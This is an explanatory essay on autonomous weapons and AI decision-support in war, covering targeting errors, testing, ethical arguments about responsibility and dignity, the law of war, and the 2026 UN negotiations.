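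Simple tricks can defeat software that works well in ordinary conditions. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking Marines, which is much narrower than learning to recognise a person.

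Russia has also tried simple tricks, laying tyres on the wings of parked aircraft and painting the outlines of aircraft and submarines on concrete. The tyres may hide the real aircraft, and the paintings may attract missiles to bare concrete. Worse, an enemy could make a civilian object look military so that a drone attacks it.

When many drones run the same software, they share its mistakes. Suppose 50 pilots each see one ambulance of a certain type, and each has a 2% chance of mistaking it for an army truck. On average, one of them will make that mistake. If 50 drones run software that always mistakes this type of ambulance for an army truck, all 50 may attack. One software update could correct the whole fleet, which is much easier than retraining 50 pilots, but someone has to notice the error first.

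A mistake is hard to notice when the drone sends no video and destroys itself on impact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that in jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. A second drone could sometimes film the strike, but the footage would not show why the software picked that target. The lack of records hinders investigators and also the army, whose developers need examples of the software's mistakes to correct them.

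Software that keeps learning in combat would be even harder to check. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that most AI systems stay fixed after training, whereas "continual learning" systems update themselves with new data. A test of such a system covers only the version that existed that day, and an enemy could use camouflage or decoys to teach the system something false. The article does not claim that the drones in Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia learned this way. An army can avoid the problem by freezing the software before use, but if it often retrains the software to keep up with new camouflage, it would still have to retest it just as often.

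### Can testing and limits contain the errors?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that armies can test a weapon, confine it to a certain area and time, and let it attack only a few types of object.

Testing can show that errors are rare, but it takes many trials. If a weapon has a probability *p* of attacking the wrong thing in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/*p* trials without an error. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 error-free trials.

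Developers can run most of these trials in simulation or on recorded video, but the results hold only for conditions like those in the test. Three thousand successes against green trucks are little evidence that a system can handle striped ones, and the DARPA system would have passed any number of tests in which Marines walked normally. An army could pay a team to invent tricks, as DARPA in effect did, and repeat the tests after every update.

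Because of the base-rate problem, limiting the area a drone searches can prevent far more errors than modestly improving its software. If a drone recognises 90% of military trucks and wrongly accepts 2% of civilian vehicles, about 69% of its possible targets will be civilian on roads with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. In an area with 10 of each, the share falls to about 2%. The user has to know that the civilians have left and will stay away during the search. The drone also needs an accurate position, which is harder to get when the enemy jams satellite navigation.

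Restricting a weapon to a narrow category of target helps most when civilians own nothing similar. Tanks and air-defence radars are suitable targets, while people are among the worst, because a fighter may look like a civilian or may be trying to surrender. A narrow category is not enough by itself, since a propane tank is a specific object but can be civilian.

These limits work best where armies already use autonomy, such as against missiles at sea. An army could probably also keep to them when targeting Shahed drones, or tanks in a strip of the front that civilians have left. They are much harder to follow when a drone searches for supply trucks on busy roads far behind the lines, where jamming and distance make it hardest for a pilot to stay in contact.

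## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it errs less often?

Even a well-tested autonomous weapon confined to a small area would sometimes attack the wrong person, as soldiers do. Suppose soldiers attack 1,000 people in a year and 40 of them are civilians mistaken for fighters, while an autonomous weapon given the same task would make that mistake only 20 times. Both would carry out the same number of strikes and cause the same harm to bystanders.

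No army has published evidence that it has an autonomous weapon for use against people that errs less often than humans do. The case is still useful because if we assume the machine is more accurate, anyone who still objects needs a reason other than accuracy.

### The argument from fewer errors

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and that even imperfect ones could then reduce civilian deaths. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* gives his conclusion that if a robot follows the law of war better than people do, "there may even exist a moral imperative for its use".

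The argument assumes that an army should choose whichever method kills the fewest civilians for the same military aim. It also assumes that robots can outperform soldiers. Arkin (2009), in *Ethical robots in warfare*, expects this because engineers can build robots that don't show fear, anger, frustration or a desire for revenge. He was doing this research for the US Army, and he stressed that he expected robots to outperform soldiers "ultimately".

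Some evidence suggests that emotions affect how soldiers treat civilians. ASIS's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) cites an Army Medical Command finding that troops who were stressed, angry or mourning colleagues were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. But a robot that feels no anger could still misidentify civilians, for example by mistaking a farmer's spade for a rifle. A robot's stronger advantage may be that it can wait until the target is clearer, because it has no life to lose.

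But a soldier may feel pity or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Arkin proposes programming this restraint into the robot. In an example reported by ASIS, a robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds fire and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. This works only if the robot recognises the civilians and its programmers want to protect them.

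The comparison with soldiers also leaves out the option of using both. If the machine checked the soldiers' choices and caught 30 of their 40 mistakes, ten would remain, half as many as the machine would make alone. Arkin's own reasoning would then favour keeping the soldiers wherever there is enough time and a working radio link.

### Who is responsible for the 20 deaths?

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who could be charged when a machine does it.

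He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot learn who killed them and why.

Sparrow then argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the weapon's choice. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, or the weapon may have learned behaviour they could not predict. The commander did not control its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. The army could blame the commander anyway, but that might be unjust. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but cannot be held fully responsible for it.

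Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resemble long-range artillery, whose users take responsibility for the risk that shells will land off target. He worries about machines that form and revise their own aims, which a drone matching trucks to a profile does not do. Arkin likewise says he does not use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense of free will. If the machine in the example only matches targets to a profile, the commander who sends it out can be responsible in the same way as an artillery officer.

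In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that, for more independent machines, a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. A defence minister who volunteered could hardly call this unfair. But the minister would not have chosen who died, so the victims' relatives would get only part of the answer Sparrow thinks they are owed.

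Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They argue that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children committed, and that anyone who gives a lethal task to a machine not competent to do it is likewise responsible for the results.

They do think that a competent machine could kill people without anyone being to blame, and they compare this to a bridge collapse. If a bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody may be at fault. Likewise, regulators could set a suitable standard for a weapon, engineers could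 meet it and commanders could follow the rules, and the weapon might still kill some civilians. Nobody would then deserve blame, though someone might owe the families compensation.

The same is true of some human mistakes. The USS Vincennes killed 290 people, yet the inquiry found that the captain had acted properly given what he knew. Many of the soldiers' 40 mistakes in the example could also be reasonable. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to decide who answers for a weapon before anyone uses it, but it does little to justify accepting 40 deaths instead of 20.

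### When is the remaining risk fair?

Simpson and Müller don't think a lower death toll is enough to justify a weapon, because it also matters who bears the risk. They compare several policies for 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Does anyone's risk rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 | No |
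| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 | No |
| Shift risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 | Yes, fivefold for 1 million people |
| Remove risk for half the people and halve it for the others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 | No |

Shifting risk to a minority seems unfair, even if it causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk. Simpson and Müller think using autonomous weapons can resemble halving everyone's risk, because the attacking army's soldiers escape danger and civilians on the other side face less of it. They would allow such weapons provided that the risk to those civilians is lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as technology can make it.

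Halving the number of mistakes doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 10,000 civilians live in the area and each is equally likely to be killed by one of the soldiers' 40 mistakes, a risk of 0.4%. The machine makes only 20 mistakes, but all of them kill people among the 500 who drive a van that the software confuses with an army truck. Those drivers' risk rises from 0.4% to 4%. An army therefore needs to know who is likely to be killed by mistake as well as how many.

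The gain would also disappear if the army used the machine to attack more than twice as many people. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that governments with such weapons may be too ready to go to war.

### Does a person have a right to a human decision?

Some critics object to the machine's 980 correct strikes as well as its 20 mistakes. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people should not delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a similar objection in a 2013 report and called for a moratorium.

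According to the argument from dignity, killing someone is so serious that another person, who understands what death means, must decide to do it. An autonomous weapon only compares sensor readings with a profile. On this view, if nobody considers the individual, the weapon's users wrong even an enemy soldier they may lawfully kill.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants, or even show disrespect, in a way that accepted weapons do not. A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference illusory. An artillery crew, for example, may never see the soldiers it kills.

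Defenders of autonomous weapons can compare them more convincingly to artillery than to landmines. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and many states have banned them. An artillery officer chooses a place and a time and can ask who is there. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over a small area can do much the same.

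The disagreement therefore depends on whether the person has to consider each individual or only the attack as a whole. If each individual must be considered, the objection also applies to much artillery fire and bombing. If the attack as a whole is enough, a tightly limited autonomous weapon could be acceptable. The objection is strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area, because their users cannot know who will be there.

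Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They expect people to get used to robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and to stop seeing death by robot as a special insult. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so familiarity alone would not refute the objection.

Civilians may also care more about surviving than about who makes the decision. If the machine's mistakes are spread evenly, each of the 10,000 civilians faces a 0.2% risk from the machine and a 0.4% risk from soldiers, which is a good reason to choose the machine. The enemy soldier doesn't have this reason, because fewer mistakes don't protect someone the army means to kill.

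### Does it matter why someone kills?

Suppose two soldiers lawfully shoot at the same enemy fighter. One wants to protect a village and the other enjoys killing. Most people would think worse of the soldier who enjoys it, even though the result is the same.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons are wrong partly because they cannot act for the right reasons. They also argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects their case and Sparrow's responsibility argument, claiming that both rest on an incoherent assumption.

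One way to explain the difficulty is to ask whether the machine really decides anything. If it carries out people's decisions, their reasons are the ones that matter, just as nobody asks about the motives of a missile's guidance system. If it makes its own decisions, critics have to explain how it can do so without acting for reasons. Either way, a soldier's better motives seem a poor justification for 20 more civilian deaths.

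The claim about rules is harder to dismiss. Developers can train software to distinguish a tank from a bus because people agree on the right labels, but they have no agreed answers for training it to judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a radar station. A machine could halve misidentification and still judge proportionality badly. This supports limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians, but it doesn't show that every use is wrong.

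### When a person is nominally in charge

Some of these objections also apply to decision-support systems. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar and other data into icons marked as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

An army that uses a decision-support system always has a person to hold responsible, but that may make the injustice worse. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. An officer working that fast is unlikely to find most errors, yet could take the blame for them.

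The dignity objection applies if the officer sees only a label and a score, because the officer then knows little more about the targeted person than the machine does. It is much weaker if the officer examines the evidence, considers the likely harm and is free to refuse. The objection about acting for the right reasons also depends on what the officer does, since an officer who approves a strike only because the software recommended it adds little reasoning of their own.

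People who oppose autonomous weapons on these grounds should therefore also oppose letting someone hurriedly approve strikes that software recommends. An army cannot answer their objection just by saying that a person approves every strike.

### What "outweigh" means

Whether the 20 lives saved outweigh the loss of human control depends partly on what "outweigh" means. If it means comparing total expected harms, the army should use the machine because it kills 20 fewer civilians, unless its other effects, such as making wars more likely, do more harm than those 20 deaths would. Human control then matters only for its effects. Simpson and Müller describe Arkin's argument this way.

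Others treat human control as a constraint that no number of lives can override. Many people think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. If letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in that way, saving 20 lives doesn't justify it, and neither would saving 20,000. Sparrow's responsibility argument has this form because it makes responsibility a condition of fighting justly at all. Defenders of this constraint must accept some deaths that the machine would have prevented, although they can ask the army to prevent them in other ways, such as better training.

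A constraint can also give way when enough is at stake, a view philosophers call threshold deontology. If *S* is the number of lives the machine saves and *T* is the threshold, the army may use it only if:

*S* > *T*

Setting *T* at zero gives much the same answer as adding up lives, while an infinite *T* makes the ban absolute. If *T* is 100, saving 20 lives is not enough to override the ban, but saving 500 is.

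It is hard to justify a particular threshold and to decide what counts towards it. If the machine saved 20 lives a year, it would pass a threshold of 100 in its sixth year, although nothing about it had changed. If the army counted each attack separately, the machine might never pass. Simpson and Müller avoid choosing a number, because their test is whether the weapon reduces the risk to the civilians who face it.

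### What do people in nine countries accept?

In early 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked people to rate military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is the midpoint. The table shows average ratings for three of the six uses. The last column shows how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, also from 1 to 7.

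| Country | Analyse satellite images | Identify air-strike targets | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
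| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

Only British respondents rated the fully autonomous system below the midpoint on average. Yet people in every country tended to agree that machines should never make such decisions alone. The wording may explain some of this tension, because respondents were asked about a "defence system" attacking enemy units on a battlefield, with no mention of civilians or mistakes.

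The averages may also overstate support, because they leave out people who did not answer. The share who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to give no rating at all.

The survey had no question about a machine that makes half as many mistakes as soldiers. Even if it had, majority approval would not settle whether using one is wrong, because a majority can accept a wrong done to other people, and the people an army might kill usually live in another country. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

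Belief in the general benefits of AI predicted support for the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral objections predicted opposition to it. Someone who views autonomous weapons more favorably because AI helps the economy has not answered the arguments about responsibility or dignity.

Opinion is more relevant to Simpson and Müller's claim that convention helps determine what counts as disrespect. Autonomous killing was the least accepted of the six uses in all nine countries surveyed. If Simpson and Müller are right, this is evidence that the convention has not yet changed.

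## What do law and state policy require?

The law of war already limits how armies may use AI, although no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. According to Anews, such weapons "are not operating in a legal vacuum". People who say these systems act without legal constraint are wrong about the rules but have a better case about enforcement, since armies mostly judge their own compliance and the victims of an honest mistake usually have no claim against anyone.

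### Applying the rules to the truck

The legal duties fall on the people who plan and order attacks, whatever software they use. If decision-support software labels a truck at a farm an "ammunition carrier", the label is evidence, and the officer must still do everything feasible to check it.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Most states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt begins. Older intelligence rarely came with a numerical estimate of certainty, but software often produces one. If Lavender was right about 90% of the names on its list, as the Israeli officers said, someone had to decide whether a 10% chance of error was enough doubt to consider each person a civilian.

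An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has to make the same judgement in advance, for every truck it might find. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, who points out that after launch a fighter may surrender or be wounded, which makes it unlawful to attack him, or civilians may enter the area. An attack is illegal if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. Human Rights Watch notes that this is so even if no civilian is hurt.

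Proportionality is harder to apply. Suppose a drone is equally likely to find an ammunition truck at any of ten points along a road. Nine are beside empty fields, and one is beside a market where the blast would kill 30 civilians. The attack would kill three civilians on average, so a commander who averaged over the whole road might approve it, though nobody would accept 30 deaths to destroy the truck. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander has to assess each strike the weapon might make, so the launch is unlawful unless the drone is kept away from the market. An officer using a decision-support system can see where the truck is and wait until it leaves the market.

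Precautions include calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian, but nobody can do that after a drone has lost its link. The law requires only feasible precautions, so an army can argue that jamming left it no alternative. That argument is weaker if a drone on a fibre-optic cable could have carried out the attack.

Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot defend itself by citing time pressure it created. If that is right, the pace of the first day in Iran would not excuse the failure to check the Minab school, because American leaders had chosen that pace.

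### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

Additional Protocol I also requires its members to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

A lawyer reviewing a drone that recognises trucks needs to know how often it is wrong on roads like those where the army will use it. Lawyers can assume that next year's artillery shells will behave like this year's, but if developers retrain the drone's software every month, lawyers must either review it every month or let soldiers use versions that nobody has reviewed.

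Governments have not settled which changes require a new review. France and the United States both called this question unresolved at a UN meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

It is less clear whether the duty covers decision-support systems, which are not weapons. They may still count as a means or method of warfare, and Human Rights Watch treats legal review as one way to find out how they behave. An army that reviewed only the missiles used at Minab would have learned nothing about the database that led to the strike.

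### Who answers for a mistake?

Heyns warned in the 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". That claim about accountability is too strong for some cases, because someone who knowingly sends a drone to kill civilians commits a war crime regardless of how the drone selects its targets.

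Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. A colonel who learns that a crew keeps sending drones to attack shoppers at a market therefore has to act. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. If the crew honestly and reasonably believed that the market was empty, there may be no crime for which to hold the colonel responsible.

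Many cases fall between malice and honest error. A commander might know that a weapon often misidentifies ambulances as army trucks and use it near a hospital anyway. International courts have not agreed whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime.

A state can be responsible even if no court can identify a guilty person. The expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed in its United Nations (2022) report that states are responsible for internationally wrongful acts involving these weapons. Failing to take feasible precautions is such an act. The UN mission on Iran found such a failure at Minab, so the United States may be responsible for the deaths even if nobody involved meant to hit a school.

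The law leaves a gap when civilians die even though everyone complied with it. Crootof explains that if nobody acted wilfully, nobody is criminally liable, and if the state did nothing wrongful, it isn't responsible either. She thinks both standards are appropriate but together leave a loophole for accidents. Neither international nor domestic law gives the victims a remedy. They can't easily sue the manufacturer, because the US government shields its military contractors from product liability.

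The gap existed before AI, but AI may widen it. If an analyst relies on the software's label, and the developer relied on the army's data to train the software, both may have acted reasonably and still contributed to a death.

Crootof proposes ways to compensate civilians harmed in wartime accidents. If payment did not depend on fault, a family would have to show that an army's strike caused the harm, but not whether a person or a program made the mistake. That would help in cases like the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, where the US military could not say whether AI was involved.

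The United States set a partial precedent in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. The agreement, worth about $249,000 per victim, came eight years after the deaths and followed a case that Iran brought at the International Court of Justice, which few families' governments are able to do.

Crootof also expects compensation to give armies a reason to learn from accidents. This is plausible only if the sums are large enough for a defence ministry to notice, and $61.8 million is small compared with the cost of an air campaign. The scheme might still help by forcing armies to investigate each claim. The main obstacle is that states would have to volunteer to pay for deaths they consider lawful.

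### What governments require of their own forces

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026) still relies on the 2023 version in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets.

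The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, so an officer who chooses the area, time and type of target may be exercising enough judgement. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. Exceptions include some defences against incoming missiles. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that the United States was pushing to use fully autonomous AI-guided weapons.

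Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticised Britain's plans over human control and over the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to show that a machine chooses targets as carefully as the people it replaces.

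Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants no outside rules on how they do it. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said in September that the "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states" and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. A requirement for human control would hardly constrain a state that could decide for itself what counts as control.

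China has long been more open to new law. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries calling for new rules, but noted that it supported a ban only on using the weapons, which would leave it free to develop and build them. In September 2026 China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the proposal for treaty negotiations in November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. For decision-support systems, Israel's military says that analysts must examine each target independently, but its application of this rule in Gaza is disputed.

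Ukraine's defence ministry does not allow full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of *Guardian* reporting, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a new treaty protocol. Ukraine would be taking a risk if it accepted limits that Russia refused.

### What the UN talks have produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

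In September 2026 an expert group of governments agreed on "elements" for a possible instrument, including a description of lethal autonomous weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by their operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record on the last day that the final wording covers what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A drone like the Hornet might therefore fit the description if it can find and strike targets alone, even while its users keep that function switched off.

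Delegates argued over an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an eyewitness account by a South Korean campaigner, reports Pakistan's fear that an army might describe a group by its appearance, such as people in khaki carrying long objects, and let the machine find anyone who matched. The ICRC and several states wanted "group of specific targets" instead, but lost. The chair then recorded an understanding that addresses much of Pakistan's worry. Five trucks that an officer has already picked out would be a specific group, but "flatbed trucks on this road" would not, because the weapon would decide which trucks to hit. The understanding is in the meeting record, so a government could later argue that it carries less weight than the text.

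States also argued over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted control first. Egypt objected that an army might then claim to comply just by fitting the machine with safeguards. Control came first in the final text, but Ireland and Norway won a sentence stating that "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance". People must also put those measures into practice. An officer might meet these requirements by limiting a drone to a small area for ten minutes, without seeing any of its targets.

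Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the draft, which lost its references to ethics, predictability, explainability and traceability. The loss of traceability matters most to investigators. The elements are not binding, and Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that they created no new obligations and did not require constant human control.

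In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. No single state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the resolution cannot force states to negotiate.

The convention's review conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes in detail how the proposal was weakened, though he belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty. At around two in the morning, the draft still contained an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia objected, both phrases had been removed.

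States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. An expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Conference president Julien Thöni said the talks would clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

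Campaigners blame both Russia and the United States. But diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept.

The resulting mandate is weak, but it goes further than earlier ones. States told the expert group to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 (United Nations, 2025). They have now told it to write the instrument itself. Under the consensus rule, Russia can still block the instrument's adoption in 2028.

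### Is existing law enough?

Most governments want new law, but the totals depend on how support is measured. According to Reuters, about 100 states favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to negotiate, including 70 of the convention's members (55%). The October resolution received 163 votes, which shows wider support for negotiating, but a state could vote for it and still prefer a non-binding result.

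The ICRC wants a treaty to make its proposed bans and limits binding. Gisel asks how anyone can limit a weapon's effects if nobody can predict them. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" if each government applies the general rules in its own way. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joins Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International in urging states to act before armies come to depend on these weapons.

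The United States would rather work out in more detail how existing law applies. It told the September meeting that states could voluntarily exchange information about how they meet their obligations, which would also build confidence. India warned against stigmatising new technology.

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so banning unpredictable ones might add little. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would add to existing law, but it would also forbid a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Russia claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, though it gave no evidence at the meeting.

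The most serious practical objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that the states most likely to use them may not join. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, as some campaigners now propose for autonomous weapons. Most of the world joined, but Russia and the United States did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly leave Ukraine bound by a ban that Russia had not joined, and outsiders would find cheating harder to detect than with mines.

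Even so, existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify, for example, whether a drone may search 50 kilometres of road for an hour, so armies will answer such questions differently. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* states that the expert group concluded that year that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The group set no figures. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, argues that the talks have stalled because states treat a binding treaty as the only thing to decide. Switzerland still wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. A non-binding text with precise limits on area and time might restrain an army more than a treaty that only repeated the duty to be careful.

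### Rules for intelligence and decision support

The new UN mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty would not have affected the Minab strike. The ordinary law of war does apply when people use decision-support software in an attack.

The General Assembly has opened a separate discussion of military AI. Governments, experts and campaigners held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 under the Assembly's resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch asked them to develop common practices for testing, auditing and post-strike review. In October the UN's disarmament research institute announced a forum to define key terms and work on standards for companies, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*.

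Outside the UN, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers weapons as well as software for intelligence and decision support, and sets out what states "should" do, such as training users and having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar documents. Human Rights Watch objects that the language of "responsibility" is vague and may obscure states' existing duties.

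| Rules | Intelligence analysis | Decision support | Autonomous weapons | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war on attacks | When attackers rely on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal review of new weapons | Rarely | Unsettled | Yes | On members of Additional Protocol I |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Mostly not | Yes | On US forces, as internal policy |
| UN expert group's elements | No | No | Lethal ones | No |
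| Political Declaration and REAIM documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The military AI rules that cover decision-support software are therefore voluntary, while the binding rules are general and predate the software. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds may be breaking the duty to verify it. But no international rule specifies how long a check must take, what evidence the screen must show or whether anyone must keep a record.

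## Can the benefits be kept without the risks?

One way to find out is to give a person the information, time and power to refuse each strike, and see how much of the benefit remains for each use of military AI. If a benefit survives this check, an army can have it without losing human control. Otherwise, the army has to choose between them.

| Use of AI | Does the benefit survive the check? | What the army loses |
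|---|---|---|
| Verifying arms agreements | Yes | Almost nothing, because nobody is about to fire |
| No-strike checks | Yes | Seconds or minutes per alert, and some lawful strikes because of false alarms |
| Planned targets | Yes | Some speed, or the staff needed to keep it |
| Fleeting targets | Mostly, if the review is short | Targets that move during the review |
| Jammed drones | Only if the pilot chooses the target before the link fails | Targets the drone would have found afterwards |
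| Missile defence | No, if missiles arrive within seconds | Possibly the ship, if the crew has to approve each shot |

People have time to review planned targets because buildings don't move. At 30 minutes per target, 20 people could review 1,000 targets in 25 hours. The United States could have reviewed its first-day targets in Iran this way by starting earlier or by striking some of them on the second day, though delaying strikes would have given Iranian forces time to leave some sites.

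When targets are fleeting, how much of AI's benefit an army can keep depends on how long human review takes. Suppose missile launchers stay in one place for up to 30 minutes, with every length of stay equally likely, and an army spots each one as it arrives. If the army needs 20 minutes to identify and hit a launcher, it will hit a third of them. If AI cuts this time to five minutes, the army will hit 83%. Adding a one-minute review lowers the figure to 80%, so the army keeps nearly all of the gain. A ten-minute review lowers it to 50%.

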